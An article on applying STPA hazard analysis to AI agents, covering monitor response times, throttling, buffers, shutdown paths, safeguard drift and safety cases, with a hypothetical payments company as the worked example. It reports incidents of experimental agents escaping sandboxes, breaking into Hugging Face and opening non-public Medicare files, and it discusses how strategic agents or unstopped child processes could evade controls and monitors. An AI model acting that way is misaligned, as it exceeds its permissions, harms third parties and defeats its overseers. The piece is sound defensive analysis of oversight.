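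| Action | When nobody can undo the harm any more | Is a 36-minute response in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the only copy of a volume | At once | No |
| Sending one customer's card details to another | At once | No |
| Issuing a refund that the bank pays out an hour later | After 60 minutes | Yes, with 24 minutes to spare |
| Deleting a volume that the storage service keeps for 30 days | After 30 days | Yes |

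The refund's margin disappears if the review period starts later than the action. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI's monitor reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion. If the payments agent issues a wrong refund ten minutes into a three-hour run, such a monitor may not raise the alert until 200 minutes after the mistake. By then the money has gone and the agent has finished, so it is too late to stop either. The description also suggests that the 30 minutes cover only the automated review, so a human review may start even later.

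OpenAI has since shortened the wait. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the company checks its internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent summarises earlier work to make room in its context window. It is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Even then, an action taken just after a check could go unchecked for up to 30 minutes.

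Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring flagged a model within 15 minutes of it reaching the live internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 108 actions in those 18 minutes, and more while the reviewer decides what to do and stops it. The article also reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

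That would have left responders plenty of time to prevent the break-in, but the same half-hour would be useless against a deletion that takes nine seconds. The replay tests only detection. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that it is the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The July incident also began in evaluations where these monitors were not running, so faster monitors would not have helped there.

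### Throttling, buffering and reversibility

If oversight is too slow, Carlucci and colleagues would have the system buffer the agent's outputs or throttle the agent, which means making it act less often. At one action a minute instead of six, the agent takes 36 further actions during a 36-minute response instead of 216. The payments company can set the interval between actions by dividing its response time by the number of wrong actions it could tolerate. If it could tolerate six wrong refunds, the agent may issue one refund every six minutes.

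The rate limit should change with the response time. When one engineer is dealing with several faults at night and would need two hours to respond, the same tolerance allows one refund every 20 minutes. A rate limit in the operational envelope calculated for a fully staffed afternoon would be too high. Throttling also helps only with harm that builds up, and would not stop an agent from permanently deleting the only copy of a volume.

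Unlike an approval gate, a buffer holds each action for a set time and then lets it take effect unless someone objects. If the buffer holds edits to transaction records for 45 minutes, a response that takes 36 minutes arrives nine minutes before the first wrong edit takes effect. The agent can keep working at full speed, but the buffer also delays correct edits by 45 minutes. That delay is tolerable for edits to old records but not for restarting a failed payment service.

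The agent's inputs also need to show that an edit is pending. Otherwise the agent may read the old amount, treat the edit as failed and send it again. The buffer can't release edits on a timer alone, because the monitor may be down for those 45 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues have the system hold outputs until oversight has adequate coverage, so a monitor outage should stop the countdown.

Making an action reversible increases the time available to respond without changing the response time. If the storage service keeps deleted volumes for 30 days, the engineer has that long to respond to a command that would otherwise have left no time. Retained volumes still take up space, and a clean-up may have to move them to a cheaper disk. Restoring a volume may also take four hours, during which customers cannot pay, and getting the data back does not undo that loss. Reversal cannot help once card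 details have leaked, so the company has to prevent leaks with permissions, gates or a buffer.

The extra time exists only while the means of reversal works. If a system loses its ability to roll back, Carlucci and colleagues require it to restore that ability before the agent takes any further safety-relevant action. Under that constraint, the payments agent could not delete anything on a night when the backup job failed.

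### Stops that fail or do damage

Even with an early alert, the decision to stop the agent can take too long. Suppose the engineer sees the wrong edits at 2 a.m., but company procedure requires the operations manager to authorise any stop, and the manager answers at 2.40. The constraint is that whoever receives the alert must be able to stop the agent alone and explain the decision afterwards. For the fastest kinds of harm, a program has to decide.

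Quick stops are also risky because some will interrupt an agent that is working normally. Carlucci and colleagues expect such a false alarm to make people less willing to issue or obey the next stop. The payments company can reduce this harm by pausing the agent first, so that the policy layer holds its calls and the engineer can release them five minutes later.

Stopping the agent does not correct results that automated pipelines have already passed on. Suppose the agent enters a wrong amount at 3.00, a settlement program copies it at 3.05, and the company sends a payment file to a bank at 3.30. Stopping the agent at 3.36 prevents the next wrong edit but leaves three wrong figures, one of them at the bank. The company must be able to trace each of the agent's changes to everything that used it. It should also keep the agent's edits out of outgoing payment files until the response time has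 passed.

Some stop commands depend on the agent's cooperation. A scaffold may act on a stop request only between tool calls, so a call that hangs can delay the stop indefinitely. The company needs a shutdown path that works whatever the agent is doing. Carlucci and colleagues name three such paths: shutting down the infrastructure the agent runs on, cutting its network connection and revoking its credentials.

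Child processes, programs that an agent has started, may keep running after the agent has ended. If the payments agent launched a deletion script in the background or scheduled one for midnight, killing the agent does not stop the script. The constraint is that a stop must cover everything the agent started. The engineer should confirm the stop in the storage service's log, because a status page can show the agent as stopped while the script is still running.

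A stop can also corrupt data by arriving halfway through an operation. If an engineer kills the agent after it removes a customer's balance from one record but before it adds the balance to another, the money is in neither record. A killed process may also leave a lock on the refund table, which stops other programs from issuing refunds. The agent's work therefore needs safe stopping points. For the balance, the company can use a database transaction, which applies both changes or neither. For a storage volume, the agent can copy the data and check the copy before it deletes the original. Locks should expire automatically.

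Safe stopping points conflict with a fast shutdown if the agent has to reach them itself. Carlucci and colleagues describe a process that detects the termination signal and acts quickly before it ends, and a grace period would give it more time to do so. The payments company can avoid the conflict by leaving the database to finish or cancel the work in progress. It would stop the agent in this order:

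1. The policy layer rejects all new calls from the agent and from anything it started.
2. The database completes or cancels the transactions already under way.
3. The access service revokes the credentials.
4. The engineer shuts down the machine the agent runs on and checks the logs for further calls.

If the logs show calls that bypass the policy layer, the engineer should revoke the credentials first, even if that might leave an operation half-finished.

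Reversing the agent's work can do more damage than the agent did. An engineer who restores last night's database backup to remove twelve wrong amounts also erases every payment customers have made since. The company needs to be able to reverse the agent's changes individually and to test this rollback regularly on a copy of the live system. The tests also measure how long a rollback takes, which the company needs to know for the timing condition.

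The company must also be able to operate without the agent. If nothing else can restart the payment service, an engineer may hesitate to stop the agent during an outage because customers would be left unable to pay. Carlucci and colleagues rule out dependencies that prevent a safe shutdown. A simple restart program, or an engineer who has practised the restart, would remove this dependency.

### Slow feedback in the Medicare portal case

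In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending from published figures. The agent was running in internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare.

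| Control loop | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agent | 19 June: the agent opens the files | 12 August: OpenAI has documented the incident by this date | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's notice to the agency | 12 August | 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia's reading of the notice | 10 September | 11 September: staff see the email | Almost 36 hours |
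| Services Australia's check of the report | 11 September | 15 September: staff confirm the weakness | Four days |
| The agency's warning to the rest of government | 10 September | 19 September: the Prime Minister's office knows | Nine days |

Services Australia's own monitoring does not appear in the table because it seems to have detected nothing. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation will examine why.

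The 54 days mostly reflect when OpenAI started looking. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026) reports the company's explanation that it began reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. Without that incident, the Medicare access might have gone unnoticed for longer.

A response even an hour later would have failed the timing condition for the files, because nobody can undo a model's reading of a file. A faster response could still have shortened the time in which someone else might have used the same weakness. Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about, so this part of the delay depended on OpenAI's notice. OpenAI sent the notice to a generic inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

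The late email was also incomplete. It said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later public statement lists credentials among the material the model retrieved. Anyone who relied on the email would have had less reason to change those credentials.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it should have handled its response better. California's SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent. Whether or not that duty covers a case like this one, a fixed deadline would provide a standard for measuring the notification loop. The payments company could set its own deadline for reporting errors that reach a partner bank, with a named contact there who must confirm receipt. If the contact doesn't confirm within an hour, the engineer would phone the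 bank.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and believes that frontier training should run without live internet access. Monitoring shortens detection time. An agent training without internet access cannot reach a government portal as long as the isolation holds, so this protection does not depend on how quickly anyone responds.

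## What the analysis can and cannot establish

The payments company has used STPA to derive permission limits, approval gates, an operational envelope and a way to stop its agent. Its confidence in them depends on four premises:

1. The agent's hazards arise from interactions between parts of the system, as well as from faults in single parts.
2. The company can model who controls what accurately enough to match the real system.
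3. Working through every control action in turn finds causes that people would miss in an unstructured discussion.
4. The company can enforce the resulting constraints.

Hazards can arise even when no part is faulty, so testing the model is not enough. The analysis would miss some causes if it used the wrong control structure or its search was incomplete. If the company could not enforce the resulting constraints, it would know about dangers it could not prevent.

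### Do the hazards arise from interactions?

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a program that gives early warning of sepsis in premature babies, a program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and text-to-image models that artists use for storyboards. In one scenario, a clinician trusts or misreads a sepsis alert and makes the wrong diagnosis. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy acceptable, because the harm requires both an imperfect alert and a clinician who relies on it too much.

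The PocketOS deletion also had several contributing causes. A better model is one remedy, since a more careful agent would have deleted nothing. A token with narrower permissions would also have saved the data, and PocketOS could have made that change itself.

The objection is stronger for an agent with its own goals. Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not try to address alignment. STPA can identify what a misaligned agent could do with its permissions, but not whether the agent is misaligned, so the payments company still has to test the model. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers use both kinds of analysis.

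### Can the company model the control structure?

Rismani and colleagues drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and found that STPA's concepts carried over with some changes, such as letting a component switch roles. The sepsis alert is normally feedback because it gives a doctor information, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it.

General-purpose systems are harder to model. People can use a text-to-image platform for almost anything, so "use of the platform" was too vague a boundary for the researchers to tell who could control a given hazard. They analysed its use in making a storyboard instead. A company with a general-purpose agent would similarly have to analyse its main uses one by one, and the analysis would not cover the rest.

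STPA also represents every relationship as control or feedback. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that this captures collaboration and social influence poorly. For example, if the on-call engineer hesitates to refuse the payments agent's requests because a senior manager championed the project, no arrow in the diagram shows that pressure.

AI developers' published safety frameworks do not name some controllers, which also makes the analysis harder for outsiders. Carlucci and colleagues could still build a plausible control structure from public documents, but only a developer can check it against the real one.

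### What happens when the agent changes?

A model update can make an analysis obsolete even if the control structure diagram stays the same. The payments agent would have the same tools, commands and feedback, but might make different decisions. Rismani and colleagues found a recurring type of loss scenario in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. They advise analysts to update the analysis as the system changes, especially when the control structure does. For an agent, a new model version should be enough to trigger a review.

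*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. It separates the managed system, which does the work, from the managing system, which changes how the managed system does that work. After drawing the control structure, analysts classify each possible change by when someone can show that it is safe.

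| Type of change | When someone can show that it is safe | Example at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No need, because it does not affect safety | The agent changes the layout of its monthly cost summary |
| I | In advance, for all conditions | The policy layer limits the agent to reading logs, while a separate program can restart services |
| II | In advance, for certain conditions that the system checks before the change | The policy layer allows deletions again once the backup system confirms usable copies |
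| III | Only while the system is running | The agent rewrites its own working instructions after each task |

A model update isn't strictly a self-adaptation, because people install it, but the same question applies. If a provider replaces the model without notice, the company has no advance evidence about the new one. In that case, Rule 6 of the operational envelope requires a return to the restricted mode, which the company has already analysed.

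Diemert and Weber also require analysts to examine the managing system, which earlier methods had left out. At the payments company, for example, the policy layer might restore the agent's full permissions because of tests run on the wrong model version. Diemert and Weber tried their method on three systems from the research literature, so its value for a language-model agent in daily use is unproven.

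### Does systematic enumeration find more?

The most practical evidence comes from Google. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that two Google engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to service reliability. They found defects whose early discovery would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius's talk *STPA & AI Control* (2025) presents this as an estimate from the pilot itself. Thomas, who co-developed STPA, co-wrote Google's account.

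The pilot involved a real company and real incidents, which makes it more persuasive than a theoretical exercise. But someone had to match the defects to the incidents in hindsight, when such connections look more obvious. The pilot also included no comparison with what two engineers could have found in the same five months by ordinary review. It was about service reliability, so it is only indirect evidence about AI agents.

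Mylius's own demonstration is closer to the payments agent. He analyses a language-model agent that an AI company uses internally for research on its own sensitive code. The scenario comes from an existing sketch of a safety argument about the agent sending that code outside the company. Mylius lists six losses and prints four of the 18 hazards from earlier threat modelling. He then traces one hazard to four example loss scenarios.

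The analysis brought out human and organisational causes:

- The team responsible for the safeguards detects an attempt to send code outside but delays the shutdown, because the company wants urgent research finished.
- Security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers.
- The designers assumed that the human auditor's judgement would be reliable, and nobody checks the auditor's decisions.

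An experienced security manager might have thought of commercial pressure without any special method. STPA's advantage is that analysts have to consider what happens if a control action, such as "Shut down the deployment", comes too late. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could find these causes. The safety sketch he compares with STPA was never meant to be exhaustive, so the gaps he found in it are weak evidence of how STPA would perform against a careful discussion.

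Mylius's analysis also departs from the usual form in places. All four printed hazards describe something the agent does, whereas a hazard should be a system state. In one of his unsafe control actions, the scaffold orders a memory reset but the agent's memory isn't cleared. Under Thomas's classification, that is a correct command executed incorrectly. Mylius still identified the important problem, which is that nothing confirms the reset has worked.

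Rismani and colleagues consulted more people. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image models, she interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 participants. The part of the image-model analysis that covered preparing training data produced 22 unsafe control actions, many of them breakdowns in coordination between teams. In one, the team responsible for ethical requirements delivers them too late for the product team to use.

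These findings show that STPA can reveal organisational problems in AI development. However, the lead author carried out all three analyses and led the assessment of what the method offers. The researchers had earlier compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis on image models and preferred STPA, but they were again judging their own work. They also tried their guideline on graduate students and revised it in response. None of their three main cases involves an agent in the sense used here.

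None of these studies includes a controlled comparison on a deployed agent. In a fair test, two teams would analyze the same agent for the same number of hours, one using STPA and the other its usual method. Someone who did not know which team had produced which list of hazards would then check both lists against the agent's logs and the following year's incidents. Mylius recommends a simpler pilot, in which an AI company compares STPA's results with the risks it already knows about and records the cost. Even this pilot would provide better evidence than any of the existing studies.

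### Different analysts and poor execution

Two competent analysts may produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues point out that choosing losses, drawing boundaries, deciding what counts as a controller and grouping scenarios all take judgement. They consider this normal for a qualitative method and argue that STPA makes the judgements open to inspection. For example, an engineer at the payments company can object that the diagram omits the storage service's queue. Such an omission would be harder to spot in someone's general impression of risk.

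However, inspection helps only if someone does it. Carlucci and colleagues did not measure how much analysts differ. Rismani and colleagues suggest using several analysts with different backgrounds and comparing their lists. The payments company could have two people each draw the control structure before seeing the other's version.

Some teams also apply STPA badly. Thomas and Young audited a government-funded project that had spent several years using STPA on an important information system. The team was talented, but the project wasn't producing the expected results. The auditors scored the project against J3307, SAE's STPA standard, from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed").

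| Score | Number of items |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 2 |

The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young blame the lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training, and a plan for reviews and quality control. They note in the team's defence that SAE did not publish the standard until March 2025.

This is one project, so it does not show how common such problems are. The auditors also have a stake in the explanation, since Thomas helped create STPA and Young is a consultant, and they recommend more training and expert facilitation. If every disappointing project counts as STPA done badly, no result can count against the method. Researchers could use the scoring to avoid this problem by comparing the results of high-scoring and low-scoring projects.

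An organisation that claims a compliant analysis has to carry out J3307's steps and tasks in order and produce its deliverables. A customer can write these requirements into a contract. Thomas and Young audited the control structures, losses, hazards, unsafe control actions, scenarios and constraints, and the links between them. Auditors doing a similar review at the payments company would catch an analysis that went straight from a list of losses to a list of controls, but they could still approve a tidy control diagram that didn't match the real system.

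### STPA by language model

Working through every control action is tedious, so analysts may be tempted to give the job to a language model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this, then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers in their analysis include the language model, a set of automatic checks, a gate that holds back faulty reports and an on-call engineer. The dangers they found include a report going out with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

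The analysis produced 29 rules, 21 for what the tool writes and eight for how it operates, including one that requires it to log every call to the model. In a test with 20 adversarial cases, the 21 rules raised the mean safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no effect.

The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. But the model also writes the control structure that determines which slots exist. If it leaves out the storage service's queue, the table will look complete but contain nothing about delayed commands.

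Results also depend on which models do the analysis. When two leading models analysed the tool's own design, their output covered 18 of the 21 rules and all eight of the others. A weaker pair covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Software measured coverage by searching the text for predefined patterns, which can confirm that an analysis mentions a topic but not that its reasoning is sound.

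Tetteh and colleagues also report two problems that affect comparisons between analyses. The tool's coverage seemed to jump to 100% in an early test, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings. An early version of the tool also found total disagreement between models that had only given the same controllers different names. The payments company could use such a tool to draft its tables, but an engineer should draw the control structure first and check the draft against the real system.

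### Can the company enforce the constraints?

A constraint is easiest to enforce when it doesn't depend on how the agent behaves. For example, the payments agent can't delete a volume if it has no credential for doing so. STPA leads analysts toward such constraints because they record an unsafe control action before asking why the agent might take it.

Analysts block the routes they have thought of, but a strategic agent, one that deliberately works against its controls, may look for one they missed. No algorithm can rule out such routes in every permission system, so the company chose a system simple enough to check. That check covers permissions but not, for example, how the agent might influence the engineer who grants them.

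The analysis may not apply to very capable systems, because people may be unable to control them at all. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework can apply to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and say that no evidence can yet support that use. They also have not fully addressed systems that have several AI agents, improve themselves, or lack a single controller.

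Rismani and colleagues offer a partial reply. A control diagram also shows where nobody has control, so it could help identify an inherently uncontrollable system. If the payments company could not name any controller able to enforce a constraint, it would have a good reason not to deploy the agent. But this works only if the gap is visible in the diagram, and the arrow for a stop command would look the same whether or not the agent could evade it.

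### Safeguards that weaken over time

A constraint the company can enforce today may be weaker in a year, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with FRAM, the method behind their finding on reviewers who read the agent's explanation first. They modelled six connected activities around a coding agent: assigning the work, writing and running code, adding the code to the company's codebase, monitoring, providing infrastructure and setting policy. Policy affects the first four at once.

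In one pattern from the analysis, several safeguards weaken together through ordinary adjustments. Staff grant a few more permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review rules as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but they all weaken safeguards because the same pressures drive them, including the wish to work faster and annoyance at false alarms.

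Suppose the payments company has three independent safeguards, each of which misses one harmful action in ten. One harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. If small adjustments raise each miss rate to three in ten, 27 in 1,000 get through. Tripling each safeguard's miss rate has therefore increased the system's miss rate 27-fold. In practice, even more harmful actions would probably get through, because an unusual action that gets past one safeguard is more likely to get past the others.

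The second pattern is a sudden gap in monitoring after a model upgrade, when the alerts are still tuned to the old model. Suppose the payments company's alert is triggered by many separate deletions in a short time. A new model that combines the deletions into one script would not trigger it.

STPA had already identified the underlying hazard, that safeguards do not match the model. FRAM then explained how a company could reach that state without any single control failing. Because STPA examines control actions one at a time, analysts using it can easily overlook a series of individually sensible adjustments.

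The FRAM analysis also showed how the agent's earlier work can become the standard for judging its later work. As the agent adds code, tests and documentation, reviewers and monitors increasingly compare its new output with material it wrote earlier, so any consistent error may start to look normal.

These patterns are still hypotheses. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it offers little help with a strategic agent.

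The payments company can look for drift by testing its safeguards together. Every three months, the operations manager could send the same harmful test requests through the whole system and compare how many get through each time. Carlucci and colleagues also suggest tracking how much activity the monitoring covers, how long intervention takes after an alert, and how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer. They propose publishing only summary figures and giving the details to an auditor in confidence, because the full data could help an attacker.

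### Setting priorities without probabilities

STPA identifies how a loss could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. Suppose the payments company has time this month either to make delete commands expire or to train a second reviewer. Both would protect the transaction records, but the analysis doesn't show which would prevent more losses.

Carlucci and colleagues say they did not add probabilities because there is no established way to break loss of control into steps that researchers can measure, no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of how likely a model is to misbehave. They argue that numbers based only on public information would seem more precise than they are. Mylius likewise defends expert judgement where data is scarce and the possible harm is severe.

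This is a good reason not to invent numbers, but the company still has to decide what to address first. It can start with the scenarios that lead to its worst losses and the constraints that address several scenarios at once. Keeping deleted data recoverable for a month, for instance, would help with all four of the deletion scenarios described earlier. The company can also measure how often common events occur, such as blocked calls and wrong refunds, and use those rates where they apply. It cannot use STPA alone to claim that the risk of losing its records is below some acceptable level.

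### From the analysis to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Mylius describes how to build one from the results of STPA, with each level of the argument resting on the level below. For the payments agent, one branch might look like this:

1. The company can safely let the agent clear storage without supervision.
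2. The company prevents each of its four losses, including the permanent loss of transaction records.
3. It prevents each hazard that could lead to that loss, including unchecked high-impact changes.
4. It prevents the unsafe control actions behind that hazard, including the deletion of an only copy that no task calls for.
5. It has addressed each loss scenario for that action, including an outdated list that shows a volume in use as unused.
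6. In a test, the storage service refused to delete a volume that had come into use one minute earlier.

The links make the argument easier to update. If the company replaces its storage service, the test in item 6 no longer applies, and an engineer can trace which claims depended on it. The company can also check the argument against incidents using Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), a companion method to STPA for investigating accidents. CAST uses the same kind of control structure, so if an investigation identifies a cause that isn't in the safety case, the company knows which branch to correct.

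Mylius argues that this pattern can build confidence that the safety case has not missed any causes. But each step holds only if the list below it is complete, and the pattern can't establish that. It shows only that the company has an answer for every scenario on the list. An assessor should therefore ask how the company looked for missing scenarios, such as whether it had a second analyst work independently or compared the list with real incidents.

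A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody acts on. Mylius advises keeping the analysis focused on action, citing the Nimrod Review, an inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan. At the payments company, each piece of evidence should list the versions of the model, policy layer and storage service that the test covered. If any of them changes, the agent should lose its permission to delete without supervision until someone repeats the test.
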